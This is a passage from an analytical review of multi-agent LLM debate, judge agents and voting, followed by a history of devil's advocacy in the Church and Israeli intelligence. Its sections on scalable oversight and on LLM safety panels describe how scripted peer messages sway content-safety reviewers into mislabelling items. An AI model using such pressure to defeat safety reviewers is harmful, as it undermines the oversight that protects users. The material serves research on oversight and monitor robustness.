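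In ten mixed panels tested round by round, accuracy rose from 84.6% at Round 0 to 87.2% after one exchange, then stayed level. Agents seem to correct one another more often when they run different models, since mixed panels overturned 63.7% of their wrong Round 0 majorities, compared with 42.9% for same-model panels. But adding six more independent answers improved the vote at least as much as debate did. Debate in this study also used 3.4 times as many tokens in total as sampling and voting.

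Debate's deficit against voting depended on the make-up of the panel. When two agents ran the stronger of two models and the third ran the weaker, debate scored 2.7 points lower than voting. In panels of five built from four models, debate matched voting, and on MMLU it scored 2.8 points higher when two of the agents ran the weakest model. This was debate's only significant lead among the many arrangements the researchers tried, so it could be a chance result.

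In 19 combinations of panel and benchmark, mixed panels of weak and middling models scored at least ten points above the single-answer accuracy of their best member. In those combinations, however, voting gained 16.4 points on average, more than the 13.5 gained by debate. A single answer is also a weak baseline, because taking nine answers from one model and voting raised accuracy by 6.9 points on MMLU and 8.0 on CommonsenseQA across the whole pool of models. Sampling the best member repeatedly and voting might therefore have produced much of the gain attributed to mixing.

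Overall, the models' ability mattered more than their variety. Panels of three strong models averaged 93.7%, three middling ones 87.0%, and three weak ones 75.6%. Mixed panels fell in between, as their members' accuracy would predict. The models had at most 109 billion parameters, so the results may not hold for panels of the strongest current models. Qian's mixed panels, which included recent models, disagreed more openly than panels of copies but changed their answers about as rarely.

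### Personas instead of models

Personas are attractive because they require only one model, but that also means they can't add knowledge. Bertalanič and Fortuna speculate in *The Cost of Consensus* that different prompts change a copy's style but leave its errors correlated with those of the other copies.

*Beyond Symmetric Agents* tested personas on 23 small models. Its researchers wrote 50 deliberately extreme personas, including a "Zen master communicating in koans". To measure how different three personas were, they fed each description to the model, recorded the resulting internal activations as a list of numbers, and calculated the determinant of the table of similarities between the three lists. For only two personas with similarity s, the determinant would be 1 − s², which is 0 if they are identical and 1 if they are wholly unrelated. The determinant for three works the same way.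 For each model, the researchers found the most similar trio, the most different trio and nine in between.

All the personas lowered accuracy on average, and similar ones lowered it most. If debate needed variety, similar personas should have had no effect and different ones should have helped. The table shows the change in accuracy, in percentage points, compared with ordinary debate among copies.

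| Benchmark | Most similar personas | Most different personas |
|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | −4.3 | −2.7 |
| MMLU | −4.2 | −1.3 |
| CommonsenseQA | −7.3 | −4.4 |

The researchers call this a persona tax and suggest that playing a part uses capacity that a small model needs for the question. The effect was smaller for more capable models, which fits their explanation. They also argue that similar personas give every agent the same bias, which a vote can't remove. But the most similar trios were nearly identical evaluators that judged everything by a single metric. The personas' effects on accuracy differed by as much as 21 points, so these trios may have done badly because of what their personas required, not because they were alike.

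Replacing the most similar trio of personas with the most different had no effect on how often agents disagreed in their first answers. This undermines the basic reason for using personas, which is to give the panel more rival answers to consider. Spreading the agents' temperatures between 0.5 and 1.0 changed the accuracy of a vote by less than half a point.

Giving copies different reasoning methods had more mixed results in *M3MAD-Bench*. On text questions, one agent reasoned step by step, another first considered the general principle, and a third wrote a program. This scored 1.7 to 11.3 points below ordinary debate with all five models tested. On questions with images, where the agents used different methods suited to pictures, it scored 0.2 to 3.0 points above ordinary debate with all five. Perhaps different methods draw attention to different parts of a picture, whereas a short text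 question has fewer details that only some agents would notice. Llama 3.1 8B, which had the largest loss, may simply have been bad at some of its assigned methods.

### Variety when there is no right answer

Someone who asks for a story idea in five separate sessions doesn't want the same idea each time. Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Creative Generation via Multi-Agent Debate*, examined whether debate makes separate sessions more alike. In each session, five copies debated for two rounds and another copy chose the best final response. The researchers ran many sessions for each request. They measured variety as the effective number of distinct responses among five sessions, from 1 if all were identical to 5 if all were unrelated.

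The next table gives the results for scientific ideas based on a single keyword. Every panel consisted of copies of the model named in its row.

| Model | One agent | Debate | Debate with personas | Debate with lenses and distant peers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 2.54 | 2.47 | 2.58 | 3.04 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 2.69 | 2.44 | 2.70 | 3.51 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 3.19 | 2.72 | 3.22 | 3.71 |
| Qwen3-32B | 2.73 | 2.69 | 2.81 | 3.26 |

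Debate reduced variety for all four models, on this task and on three others: argumentative essays, practical problems with limited tools, and general creative writing. Many of the reductions were small, but variety fell in all sixteen combinations of model and task. Having one copy choose the final response probably did not cause the drop, because choosing among five responses without debate left variety close to that of a single agent.

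Less variety within a session doesn't guarantee less variety between sessions, although Nguyen and colleagues present that implication as a theorem. In the urn example, all five agents come to share one belief, but that belief can differ greatly from one urn to another. Five copies of a model could likewise agree on a different story in each session. In the experiments, they tended not to, presumably because the copies keep returning to ideas their model is already likely to produce.

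Personas brought variety back to roughly the level of a single agent. The last column shows a stronger remedy. Each copy keeps a fixed way of thinking, such as analytical or emotional, and reads only the two peers whose responses least resemble its own. This gave the most variety in all sixteen comparisons. Nguyen and colleagues also found that reading the most distant peers preserved more variety than reading two at random, with little difference in quality.

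Debate clearly improved the responses, unlike in the exam experiments. On the keyword task with Qwen3-8B, a larger Qwen model graded them at 74.0 out of 100 after debate, 69.7 after one agent refined its own work, and 67.2 when a copy chose among five undebated responses. With fixed ways of thinking and distant peers, the grade was 71.5. Extending ordinary debate from one round to five raised the grade from 69.9 to 78.0, while variety fell from 2.54 to 2.38. Human raters agreed with the grading model about as often as they agreed with one another, but they compared debate only with a single agent's work.

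## Judges and other ways of reaching the final answer

When a panel ends in disagreement, it needs a rule for choosing the final answer. A majority vote discards every minority answer, including the correct ones that make up part of the oracle gap. A judge agent, a model that reads the debate and gives the final answer, can recover a correct minority answer, but only if it can tell which answer is correct. Otherwise it will also overturn correct majorities.

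### How accurate a judge has to be

Suppose, as before, that five copies choose between two answers and that each is right with probability 0.6. Larger majorities are more reliable:

| Split | Probability | Chance that the majority is right |
|---|---|---|
| 5–0 | 0.088 | 88.4% |
| 4–1 | 0.336 | 77.1% |
| 3–2 | 0.576 | 60.0% |

A judge that is right 70% of the time, whatever the split, is more accurate than a 3–2 majority but less accurate than a 4–1 majority. If it decides only the 3–2 splits, the panel's accuracy rises from 68.3% to 74.0%. If it also decides the 4–1 splits, accuracy is only 71.6%.

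A judge that ignores the debate and answers the question afresh is equivalent to one more copy. It is right 60% of the time, so the panel's majority vote would be more accurate. To be useful, the judge has to gain accuracy from comparing the answers, which is possible because recognising a right answer can be easier than producing one. A copy that would have assumed that the percentages cancel out in the shop-price problem may notice the mistake when it reads that 1.2 × 0.8 is 0.96.

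### A copy, a different model, or a check

Another copy of the model is the simplest judge to add, but also the most likely to share the panel's mistake. Earlier experiments gave mixed results. In the study by Yao and colleagues, a Qwen judge raised the accuracy of two Qwen debaters on MMLU-Pro by 4.5 points. But two debaters who disagree have no majority, so the judge had no correct majority to overturn. In the experiments by Choi and colleagues, having one copy combine the others' answers gave worse results than using a single agent.

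A different model acting as judge may reject an answer that all the copies find plausible. But if it is stronger than the debaters, it might do just as well without them. Evaluations should therefore compare the judge's verdict with the answer it gives on its own, as well as with the panel's vote.

A judge that can check answers depends less on how persuasive the arguments for them are. It can use a calculator to find that 48 × 1.2 × 0.8 is 46.08, so an original price of 48 euros can't be right. This check works even if all five copies answered 48, because it doesn't require a different answer for comparison. But it only works for tasks whose answers can be tested, such as writing a program that has test cases or quoting from an available text.

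### Judges' own biases

Ordinary features of a prompt can sway a judge. In *Judging with Many Minds*, Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2025) asked models to compare two chatbot replies, then made a change that should not affect the verdict: swapping the order of the replies, lengthening one, adding a claim that most people preferred one, or telling the judge to reason before comparing them. The consistency rate is the percentage of verdicts that stayed the same.

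They repeated the test with a debate, in which a critic responded to the judge's first verdict and the judge could then revise it. The critic's prompt encouraged it to give a different verdict. The table shows consistency on MT-Bench, a set of open-ended questions, before the debate and after one round. The judge and critic in each row are copies of the same model.

| Model | Order swapped | Reply lengthened | Majority opinion added | Reasoning first |
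|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Distilled-Qwen-32B | 77.2 → 69.6 | 73.6 → 65.4 | 72.8 → 68.7 | 79.5 → 72.3 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 79.3 → 66.7 | 71.6 → 63.7 | 74.6 → 66.7 | 83.5 → 73.1 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 81.4 → 77.3 | 72.0 → 66.5 | 78.3 → 75.6 | 82.1 → 69.2 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 82.1 → 71.5 | 74.6 → 68.7 | 74.8 → 72.1 | 88.3 → 75.8 |

Consistency fell in all sixteen comparisons, and two more rounds of debate did not restore it. Ma and colleagues conclude that debate amplifies bias. Some of the drop could come from instability instead, since a debate adds more random sampling and a critic that tends to disagree. The consistency rate measures whether two verdicts match, so it also falls when a verdict would have changed on a second run of the same prompt.

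Consistency held up better when several models judged the replies independently, without debating, and a "meta-judge" then selected one of their verdicts or wrote its own. The meta-judge's consistency was usually within two points of a single judge's. With GPT-4o-mini as the meta-judge reading four models' verdicts, consistency after swapping the order rose from 79.3% to 85.4% on a second set of replies.

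A critic without the bias also helped. Ma and colleagues used an older Qwen model that other researchers had modified so that the order of the replies could not affect its output. After three rounds with this critic, GPT-4o-mini's consistency on MT-Bench was 83.1%, compared with 64.8% after three rounds with a copy of itself.

Judges may also start with a preference that the debate does not change. *Arbiters of Ambivalence* (Radharapu, Revel et al., 2025) tested five models on questions that divide people, including moral dilemmas and matters of taste. Two copies of a model argued opposite sides for three rounds, and a third copy picked a winner or declared a tie. On most kinds of question, the models took sides more often when judging a debate than when answering directly with a neutral option available.

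When Radharapu and colleagues had other models do the debating, each judge's share of ties barely changed. They infer that judges keep their initial stance whoever debates, but a judge could declare just as many ties and still pick different winners. In Carro and colleagues' experiment, the judge usually reached the same verdict on a question whichever models were arguing, which supports the inference more directly. Neither experiment shows that the judges were wrong, because the questions had no agreed answers. But if a judge that is a copy of the debaters behaves the same way on a factual question, it will tend to confirm an error they all share.

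### Debaters who know more than the judge

The first experiments with language models as debaters and judges in Irving's sense gave the debaters information that the judge lacked. In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (2024), two models argued over questions about a long text that only they could read. The judge did better after debate than after consultancy, in which a single model argues for one answer. With stronger judges, accuracy after debate reached 75.6%, compared with 92.5% for an expert judge. Making the debaters more persuasive raised the judge's accuracy, but making a consultant more persuasive lowered it.

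*On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (Kenton, Siegel and colleagues, 2024) extended the test to mathematics, programming, logic and questions with images. Debate beat consultancy on every task when the consultant had to defend an answer assigned at random, but those consultants were easy to beat because half of them were arguing for a wrong answer. Judges did better with debate than alone when the debaters could read a text hidden from the judge, but the results were mixed when there was no such text.

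A debater that can read a text hidden from the judge can give the judge new evidence by quoting a sentence that settles the question. Copies that all receive the same question have no such sentence to quote, and a judge running the same model shares their knowledge. A debater can still help by working out a step the judge had not tried, but the judge has to check that step with the same abilities that may have led the other copies to a wrong answer.

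Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, tested debate without hidden evidence. One copy of a model, the proposer, solved a problem and defended its solution. Another copy, the critic, then agreed or disagreed according to its own assessment. A weaker model read the problem and the exchange and judged whether the solution was right. For comparison, the proposer also defended its solution without a critic. The problems were 976 programming tasks and 120 puzzles from ARC-AGI-2, which ask the solver to infer a rule from examples of coloured grids.

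The results are macro-F1 scores, which give equal weight to identifying right and wrong solutions, so a judge can't do well just by accepting every solution.

| Task | Proposer and critic | Judge | Gain from adding a critic, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Programming | Qwen3.5-122B | Qwen3.5-35B | 14.0 (7.3 with a simpler prompt) |
| Programming | Qwen3.5-35B | Qwen3-4B | −0.2 |
| Programming | gpt-oss-120B | gpt-oss-20B | 1.4 |
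| Puzzles | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemini 3 Flash | 14.0 |
| Puzzles | Claude Opus 4.6 | Claude Opus 4.5 | 15.7 |

In the three pairings with large gains, the share of wrong solutions that the judge accepted fell by 7 to 10 percentage points, while it rejected correct ones about as often as before. Later rebuttals added nothing to the gain from the critic's first message.

Elasky and colleagues argue that debate helps only when the critic is better than the judge at spotting wrong solutions and the judge checks the critic's claims rather than just summarising them. In a review of correct verdicts, judges in the three successful pairings had usually worked through the solution themselves, but gpt-oss-20B did so in 67–82% of its correct verdicts without a critic and only 16–31% with one. Both conditions held in the same three pairings and failed in the same two, so the experiment can't show whether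 each is necessary.

In the successful pairings, judges that had read the critic's output scored within three points of the critic, so they had in effect adopted the stronger model's verdict. This is useful in oversight, where people may trust the weaker judge more than the critic, but someone who only wants the best answer could use the critic's verdict directly. If the judge is another copy of the debaters, the critic is no more capable than the judge, so the first condition will usually fail.

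A later result for AI judges is less encouraging. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026) reports that debate improved people's judgements but not those of weaker models. It also argues that experiments should ideally give debaters several advantages over the judge, such as better reasoning and more knowledge, rather than rely on hidden information alone.

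### When to overturn the majority

A judge could leave most votes alone and intervene only when the majority looks unreliable. *Minority Sentinel* (He, Qiao and colleagues, 2026) tested this on panels of GPT-4o-mini, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Claude Haiku 4.5. After two rounds of debate on 1,754 questions, 686 panels were split two to one. The minority was right in 175 of these, or 25.5%.

In the first test, GPT-4o read each debate and chose the answer. It overturned 70 majorities when the minority was right and 94 when it was not, which lowered accuracy by 1.4 points. GPT-4o was 2.2 times as likely to overturn a majority when the minority was right (40% of cases) as when it was not (18%). But cases where the minority was not right were 2.9 times as common, so that ratio had to exceed 2.9 for GPT-4o to improve accuracy.

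He and colleagues attribute the failure to blind spots that GPT-4o shares with the debaters. GPT-4o may also have failed because it intervened too readily. When they used only its scores for the two sides' reasoning, and overturned a majority only if the difference passed a set threshold, they made seven right changes and three wrong ones. The count of 94 may also be too high, because it appears to treat the majority as right whenever the minority was wrong. On questions with more than two options, both can be wrong, and switching from one wrong answer to another doesn't lower accuracy.

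The Minority Sentinel method uses a small statistical model instead of a judge, trained on 22 features of each debate. These include how often agents changed position, how often they endorsed each side's reasoning, and eight ratings from GPT-4o.

| Rule | Right changes | Wrong changes | Effect on accuracy, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always choose the minority | 175 | 511 | −19.2 |
| GPT-4o as judge | 70 | 94 | −1.4 |
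| Minority Sentinel without GPT-4o's ratings | 32 | 7 | +1.4 |
| Minority Sentinel | 39 | 9 | +1.7 |

The gain of 1.7 points is probably an overestimate, because He and colleagues chose a separate threshold for each benchmark using the same predictions they then scored. With one threshold for all six benchmarks, the gain was 1.1 points. Eleven of the 39 correct changes came from GSM8K, where the panels' vote scored only 70.8%. Three copies of GPT-4o-mini scored 94% on GSM8K in the study by Wynn and colleagues, so these questions may have been unusually hard, or the software may have misread some answers.

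The method also needs training questions with known answers. It may not transfer to copies, because its most useful features concern which side the agents endorsed, and copies are likely to endorse whichever answer their shared model tends to give.

### Declining to answer

No rule for overturning a majority helps when the whole panel agrees on a wrong answer, but the software can pass the question to a person instead of acting on the answer. *From Debate to Decision* (Wang, Xie and colleagues, 2026) uses conformal prediction to decide when to do this.

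Conformal prediction turns the panel's probabilities into a shortlist of answers. The software runs the panel on questions with known answers and records how much probability the panel gave to the right answer. It then finds the level that the right answer reached on about 95% of those questions. For a new question, it keeps every option that reaches this level. If the level is 10%, and the panel gives 80% to 50 euros, 15% to 48 euros and 5% to 60 euros, the shortlist contains 50 euros and 48 euros. The system acts alone only when the shortlist has one answer.

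The method guarantees that the shortlist contains the right answer at least 95% of the time, averaged over questions, as long as new questions resemble the ones used to set the level. This holds even if the agents are overconfident, but overconfidence makes the shortlist longer, because the level has to drop to keep right answers that the panel gave a low probability. The guarantee applies to a round chosen in advance, not to a debate that stops as soon as one answer remains.

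Wang and colleagues tested panels of Claude Haiku 4.5, DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen3-32B on 4,158 MMLU-Pro questions. Each agent gave a probability for every option, and the software averaged them. The agents initially disagreed on 1,963 questions, and 469 of these debates (23.9%) ended in a unanimous wrong answer. Across all questions, 586 of the 4,020 final unanimous answers (14.6%) were wrong.

The next table shows how often the final shortlist had more than one option, which flags the question for a person.

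| Subject and rule | Unanimous wrong answers flagged | Unanimous right answers flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Law | 97.5% | 95.9% |
| Engineering | 88.0% | 41.1% |
| Physics | 70.7% | 8.4% |
| Mathematics | 11.4% | 0.6% |
| All eight subjects | 81.9% | 31.9% |
| All eight, flagging any top probability below 95% | 79.4% | 26.8% |

About 4% of the unanimous answers that the shortlist did not flag were wrong. A person would still have to review the 39% that it did flag, most of which were right. The results varied widely by subject. In law, the method flagged nearly everything, so it hardly distinguished right answers from wrong ones. In mathematics, there were few unanimous errors, and the method missed most of them. It worked best in subjects such as physics and chemistry.

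Wang and colleagues acknowledge that simply flagging any question on which the panel's top probability was below 95% worked about as well. Conformal prediction adds the guarantee and a shortlist for the person to consider.

In law, the probability threshold that kept the right answer on the shortlist for 95% of questions fell from 2.0% at Round 0 to 0.3% after three exchanges. On the hardest questions, debate had removed most of the little probability the right answer had. The final law shortlists contained an average of 6.9 of the ten options. A panel of copies might need long shortlists too, because copies in *The Cost of Consensus* stated almost the same confidence in right and wrong answers.

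### Votes after a shared message

Safety systems sometimes use several models to decide whether content is harmful, so that a majority can overrule one model's mistake. *Social Pressure Breaks Majority Voting in LLM Safety Panels* (Hu and Qu, 2026) tests what happens when every reviewer reads the same misleading message before voting. Six different open-weight models first judged items from six datasets independently, then judged the same items again after reading lines from six scripted peers, who either gave the wrong label or abstained. The panel flagged an item if at least four of the six models called it unsafe.

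| Before the vote, reviewers saw | Harmless items the average reviewer flagged | Harmless items the panel flagged |
|---|---|---|
| No peers | 36.4% | 21.6% |
| Six peers who abstained | 56.5% | 43.0% |
| Six peers who called the item unsafe | 87.5% | 100% |

One item was a request for the best way to gut a fish. All six models judged the request safe on their own but unsafe after reading the peers' message.

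Voting reduced false alarms in the first two rows and increased them in the third. Hu and Qu calculated that independent voters with the same individual error rates would also have flagged essentially every harmless item, so the increase did not depend on the reviewers making their mistakes together. When most reviewers are likely to be wrong, voting raises the error rate, as it does when copies start with a misleading question.

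The effect was much weaker in the other direction. Reviewers who disagreed with the message switched 75.3% of the time when told an item was unsafe and 16.8% of the time when told it was safe. The panel missed 7.7% of harmful items after the wrong message, compared with 6.3% when the peers abstained.

The models differed more in their responses to another message, in which one "senior" reviewer called harmful content safe. Qwen2.5-7B abandoned 99.4% of its correct verdicts, while Mistral 7B and OLMo 2 7B abandoned none. A panel of Qwen copies would therefore probably fail on almost every such item, while a mixed panel would include some models that keep their correct verdicts.

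The peers were scripted, so these rates don't apply directly to live debate. But debating agents also read a shared discussion before they vote, and the vote can't undo an influence that has already reached most of them. Telling Qwen2.5-7B to think independently restored only 44% of the verdicts that had shifted. Hu and Qu suggest keeping the reviewers' contexts separate, or giving less weight to votes that change sharply after a shared message, but tested neither idea.

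## Devil's advocacy in institutions, and whether debating copies reproduce it

Members of a human committee can also all make the same mistake when they have heard the same discussion. Some institutions guard against this by appointing a devil's advocate, who argues against whatever the group favours. Researchers borrow this practice when they instruct a copy to disagree. Whether it works among copies depends on why it works among people, and the history and the experiments point to different reasons.

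### The promoter of the faith

The Catholic Church began using a devil's advocate in 1587, according to *How to Make the Best Decisions* (2018), a Spirituality & Health article by a psychologist who ran two experiments on devil's advocacy. The devil's advocate, officially called the promoter of the faith, argued against each candidate for sainthood and might claim, for instance, that all the miracles attributed to the candidate were fraudulent. "God's advocate" argued in favour. Most of the people deciding, including the Pope, tended to favour the candidate, and the devil's advocate was a counterweight to that bias. The process could take decades or even centuries, which left time to investigate objections.

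The Church ended the traditional role in 1983, when it streamlined the process. When it considered Mother Teresa for sainthood, it heard from the journalist Christopher Hitchens, who had already called her a fraud. One of his complaints was that she wanted to convert people to Catholicism, which the Church had little reason to hold against her. It decided his argument was irrelevant. Hitchens believed his case, which the promoter of the faith didn't have to, but he didn't share the Church's standards for a saint. An official inside the Church could at least object in terms it accepted.

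In *The Devil's Advocate's Advocate*, the philosopher Agnes Callard also thinks the role belongs inside the group. A group that punishes or venerates someone should act on reasons it understands and can defend, so it has to deliberate. The advocate protects this deliberation by being "in the group but not of it".

### The review unit in Israeli military intelligence

Egypt and Syria attacked Israel at about two in the afternoon on 6 October 1973. The Agranat Commission (1974), the official inquiry, found that Israel's military command and political leaders only began to expect total war early that morning, and that the command then expected it to start at six in the evening. The commission held the director of military intelligence and the assistant who ran his research department mainly responsible. That department was the only body in the country doing intelligence research, so nobody else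 was producing a rival assessment.

Most of the commission's remedies would have created rivals to military intelligence. *Who Should Provide Israel with Strategic Warning?* (Roll, 2025) lists four: appointing an intelligence adviser to the prime minister from outside the military, strengthening the foreign ministry's research unit, creating an analysis unit in the Mossad (the foreign intelligence agency), and restricting military intelligence to military questions. Roll concludes that these reforms mostly failed to become permanent. Military intelligence resisted them, and political leaders had little interest in forcing them through.

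Military intelligence also gained an internal critic, the Devil's Advocate unit, which did survive. The Cipher Brief's *One Year Later Lessons from Israel's October 7 Intelligence Failures* traces the unit to a recommendation by the commission. Its Hebrew name, Ipcha Mistabra, comes from a Talmudic phrase meaning roughly "the opposite is more likely". The unit's job is to question the military's assessments and the assumptions behind them.

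Before the Hamas attack of 7 October 2023, the Israeli military widely believed that Israel had deterred Hamas. The Times of Israel's *Head of IDF Devil's Advocate Unit tried repeatedly in September to warn* relays a television report that the head of the military's devil's advocate unit challenged this belief four times in the three weeks before the attack. He wrote to senior military and political decision-makers on 21 and 26 September. He spoke at an annual strategic assessment on 26 September and at a weekly debate before the head of military intelligence on 27 September. He argued that Hamas would soon start a confrontation because Israel and Saudi Arabia were moving towards normal relations and the rival Palestinian Authority was recovering.

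This account relies on a letter the officer wrote in December, after the attack. He writes that he predicted a confrontation, which might have meant rocket fire, and his reasons concern regional politics, not signs of a planned invasion. According to The Jerusalem Post, the military's own investigations found that the main failure, at every level, was not considering that Hamas might attempt a mass invasion. The unit's head seems to have rejected the prevailing view of what Hamas wanted without foreseeing the kind of attack it was planning.

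The unit had access to decision-makers, but the Times of Israel doesn't describe it as having the power to order more intelligence collection, change the forces' readiness or make commanders answer its objections. The Cipher Brief concludes that Israeli intelligence had no effective process for questioning assumptions, even though the unit existed.

A unit whose job is to object may also be easy to discount. Suppose a commander thinks there is a 2% chance that the accepted assessment is badly wrong. If the unit objects to 90% of wrong assessments and 80% of right ones, an objection raises this chance only to 2.2%. If the unit instead objected to only 10% of right assessments, an objection would raise the chance to 15.5%. There is no direct evidence that commanders reasoned this way in September 2023, but the problem applies to any permanent opponent.

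Dissent from outside the unit failed too. A 2024 report by IDA, an American defence research institute, quotes an email in which a sergeant in Israel's signals intelligence unit warned senior officers shortly before the attack that Hamas's plan was "no longer a plan only on paper". A lieutenant colonel replied to the sergeant's warnings, "It sounds imaginary to me." The sergeant believed the warning and had studied the evidence, but evidently lacked the standing to make superiors act on it.

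The mistaken assumption also extended well beyond the analysts the unit reviewed. Shapira (2025), in *Early Warning Revisited*, argues that intelligence officers and senior commanders alike failed to notice that their ideas about Hamas had become outdated. According to Roll, political leaders shared the belief in deterrence and were to a considerable extent its source. These findings are provisional, because as of June 2025 the government had not set up an official commission of inquiry.

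### Groupthink and structured conflict

The best-known psychological account of such failures comes from Irving Janis, who studied foreign-policy disasters in his 1972 book *Victims of Groupthink*. In *Amplifying Minority Voices*, Lee, Kim and colleagues (2025) summarise groupthink as the desire for consensus overriding the critical evaluation of alternatives. Groupthink is similar to normative conformity.

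The term fits panels of copies only loosely. Copies can become unanimous without any desire for consensus, because they treat one another's answers as evidence. When copies share an error at Round 0, no group process has caused it.

Groups of people who already agree tend to prefer information that supports their choice, a weakness that is relevant to copies. In experiments by Schulz-Hardt, Frey and Lüthgens, this preference was stronger the more members had chosen the same option before the discussion. The experimenters found the same pattern among managers and linked it to the greater confidence and commitment of groups that agreed from the start.

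Management researchers tried to prevent this by building conflict into the procedure. In devil's advocacy, someone attacks the group's plan. In dialectical inquiry, the opponent also defends a counterplan based on different assumptions. In 1986, Schweiger, Sandberg and Ragan compared both methods with ordinary discussion aimed at consensus. Groups that used either method made better recommendations on business cases than the consensus groups, although members of the consensus groups were more satisfied. In *Devil's advocacy and dialectical inquiry effects on face-to-face and computer-mediated group decision*, Valacich and Schwenk likewise report that past research found both methods better than approaches without conflict.

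Schweiger and Sandberg (1989), in *The utilization of individual capabilities in group approaches to strategic decision-making*, attribute the benefit to better use of members' existing abilities. Groups using either method produced better recommendations than their members did on average when working alone. But a group can beat its average member without any criticism, as the Round 0 vote does in the urn example. A more demanding test would compare the group with its best member or with a vote.

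Assigned criticism may also help members share what each of them knows. Roberto (2012) describes an experiment in which the clues to a murder mystery were scattered among the members of a group. Groups did much better when one member had to question assumptions and encourage the others to think differently. The advocate didn't have to defend a rival suspect, so the role was closer to testing an argument than to opposing it at all costs.

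### Assigned and authentic dissent

Spirituality & Health describes experiments that tested whether an assigned opponent has the same effect as someone who really disagrees. In the first, which began in 1998, four people sat at a table divided by partitions and communicated by computer. They had to agree on compensation for an injured person's pain and suffering. Each participant favoured a low amount, under $150,000. The messages they saw seemed to come from the other three, but the experimenters had written them in advance.

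In one condition, all three agreed with the participant. In the others, one of them argued for high compensation, either as a sincere opinion or because the experimenter had asked for a devil's advocate. The arguments were identical in both cases. Participants then listed their thoughts about the case. Those who had faced a sincere dissenter had more thoughts of their own and considered both sides, while those who had faced a devil's advocate mostly thought of further support for their original position.

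Nemeth, Brown and Rogers (2001), in *Devil's advocate versus authentic dissent*, then measured the solutions people produced. Groups of four discussed a management problem for eight rounds, and the experimenters' accomplice typed the same scripted objections in every condition with dissent. The accomplice was either a sincere dissenter or one of three kinds of devil's advocate: one whose real opinion was unknown, one who openly disagreed with the assigned position, and one who openly agreed with it.

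Only the sincere dissenter led participants to produce more solutions, and more creative ones. The three devil's advocates did not differ significantly from one another on any measure. Even the advocate known to believe the assigned position did not produce the benefit, although the only difference from the sincere dissenter was that the experimenter had asked the advocate to argue it. The article in Spirituality & Health suggests that people treat a role-player differently because they can't hope to change that person's mind.

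*Productive conflict in group decision making* (Schulz-Hardt, Jochims and Frey, 2002) tested discussions among real members instead of scripted messages. The 201 participants, all employees and managers, worked in groups of three. In some groups, all three had privately chosen the same option, and in others their choices differed. Half of the conditions added a devil's advocate. Real disagreement did more than the advocate to stop groups from favouring information that supported their preferred option.

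A related study compared groups on a task with a known best answer. In *Group Decision Making in Hidden Profile Situations*, Schulz-Hardt, Brodbeck and colleagues (2006) had groups of three choose one of four job candidates. Most groups faced what researchers call a hidden profile, in which each member had only part of the information and the group could identify the best candidate only by pooling it.

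| Group before the discussion | Number of groups | Chose the best candidate |
|---|---|---|
| All favoured the same wrong candidate | 28 | 7% |
| Members disagreed, and none was right | 46 | 26% |
| Members disagreed, and one was right | 42 | 62% |
| Every member had all the information | 19 | 100% |

Disagreement helped even when nobody began with the right answer: 26% of groups whose members disagreed found it, compared with 7% of those whose members agreed, although the difference was barely statistically significant (p = 0.044). Groups whose members disagreed talked for an average of 26 minutes, compared with 15 for those whose members agreed, and mentioned 71% of the available information instead of 54%. One group that agreed from the start compared preferences and chose its favourite without mentioning any of the information.

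### Where the experiments conflict

Schweiger, Sandberg and Ragan found that devil's advocacy improved decisions, while Nemeth and colleagues found no significant benefit from any of their three versions. The results conflict partly because the studies measured different outcomes. Nemeth and colleagues counted and rated solutions, while Schweiger, Sandberg and Ragan judged the quality of a group's recommendation. Schulz-Hardt and colleagues pointed out in 2006 that more creative solutions are not necessarily better.

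The scripts may matter more. Nemeth and colleagues isolated the effect of knowing that someone is playing a role by giving every dissenter the same words, but this left advocates no chance to find a flaw that nobody had noticed. In a live group, an advocate can look for such a flaw, and the others can respond with information they had not shared. The 2006 study also includes a caution that the benefits of artificial dissent may come from the structure it gives to a discussion and not from the dissent.

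Real disagreement and a devil's advocate can also work together. *The effects of authentic and contrived dissent on escalation of commitment* (Greitemeyer, Schulz-Hardt and Frey, 2009) studied groups that could keep putting money into a losing option. Groups that had both kinds of dissent were less inclined to do so. An appointed critic may have more effect when some members already have doubts.

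The amount of work the role demands may also matter. In the Behavioral Scientist interview *Stop Playing Devil's Advocate, and Other Advice for Better Decision Making*, Nemeth describes an exercise in which someone spends days writing out why a decision is wrong and then has to defend the case under questioning. She considers this about as close to authentic dissent as a procedure can get, because the work changes how the writer thinks, so the benefit doesn't depend only on persuading others.

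### Tests for substance

These cases suggest six tests of whether a devil's advocate does more than perform a ritual:

- Separate evidence: the advocate knows or can find out something that the others have not considered. Groups with hidden profiles did well only when members brought out what each of them alone knew.
- Independent judgment: the advocate's objection depends on what the advocate thinks of the case. If the role requires an objection every time, the objection is no sign of a mistake.
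- A duty to answer: someone has to deal with the objection before the decision goes ahead. The Church had a second advocate to argue the other side, whereas the lieutenant colonel could dismiss the sergeant's warning in one sentence.
- Access: the objection reaches the people who decide. The Israeli unit passed this test, since its head wrote to them and spoke in front of the head of military intelligence.
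- Protection from reprisal: dissent doesn't cost the advocate a career or a place in the group. A 2014 study that Popular Science's *Does playing devil's advocate do more harm than good?* describes found that people assigned to give negative feedback felt that their belonging was under threat.
- Power to change the outcome: a good objection can delay the decision, force a new inquiry or reverse the result.

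An advocate can pass several of these tests and still fail. The officer who led the Israeli unit had access and, by his own account, believed what he argued, and the sergeant had evidence and conviction, but neither could get the military to prepare for an attack.

How much each test matters depends on the mistake. If members hold the missing facts but don't share them, a duty to answer may be enough to bring them out. If nobody has the facts, the group needs separate evidence. If someone has presented the facts and the leaders have ignored them, another critic won't help unless that critic has more power.

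### The case that copies reproduce only the ritual

One argument against assigning copies to disagree is that devil's advocacy works by adding something the group lacks. A copy told to disagree has the same weights and evidence as the copies it opposes, so on this argument it adds only the form of disagreement.

The premise that a devil's advocate must bring new facts to help a group is too strong. The murder-mystery groups already had all the clues between them, and an appointed critic seems to have helped them use those clues.

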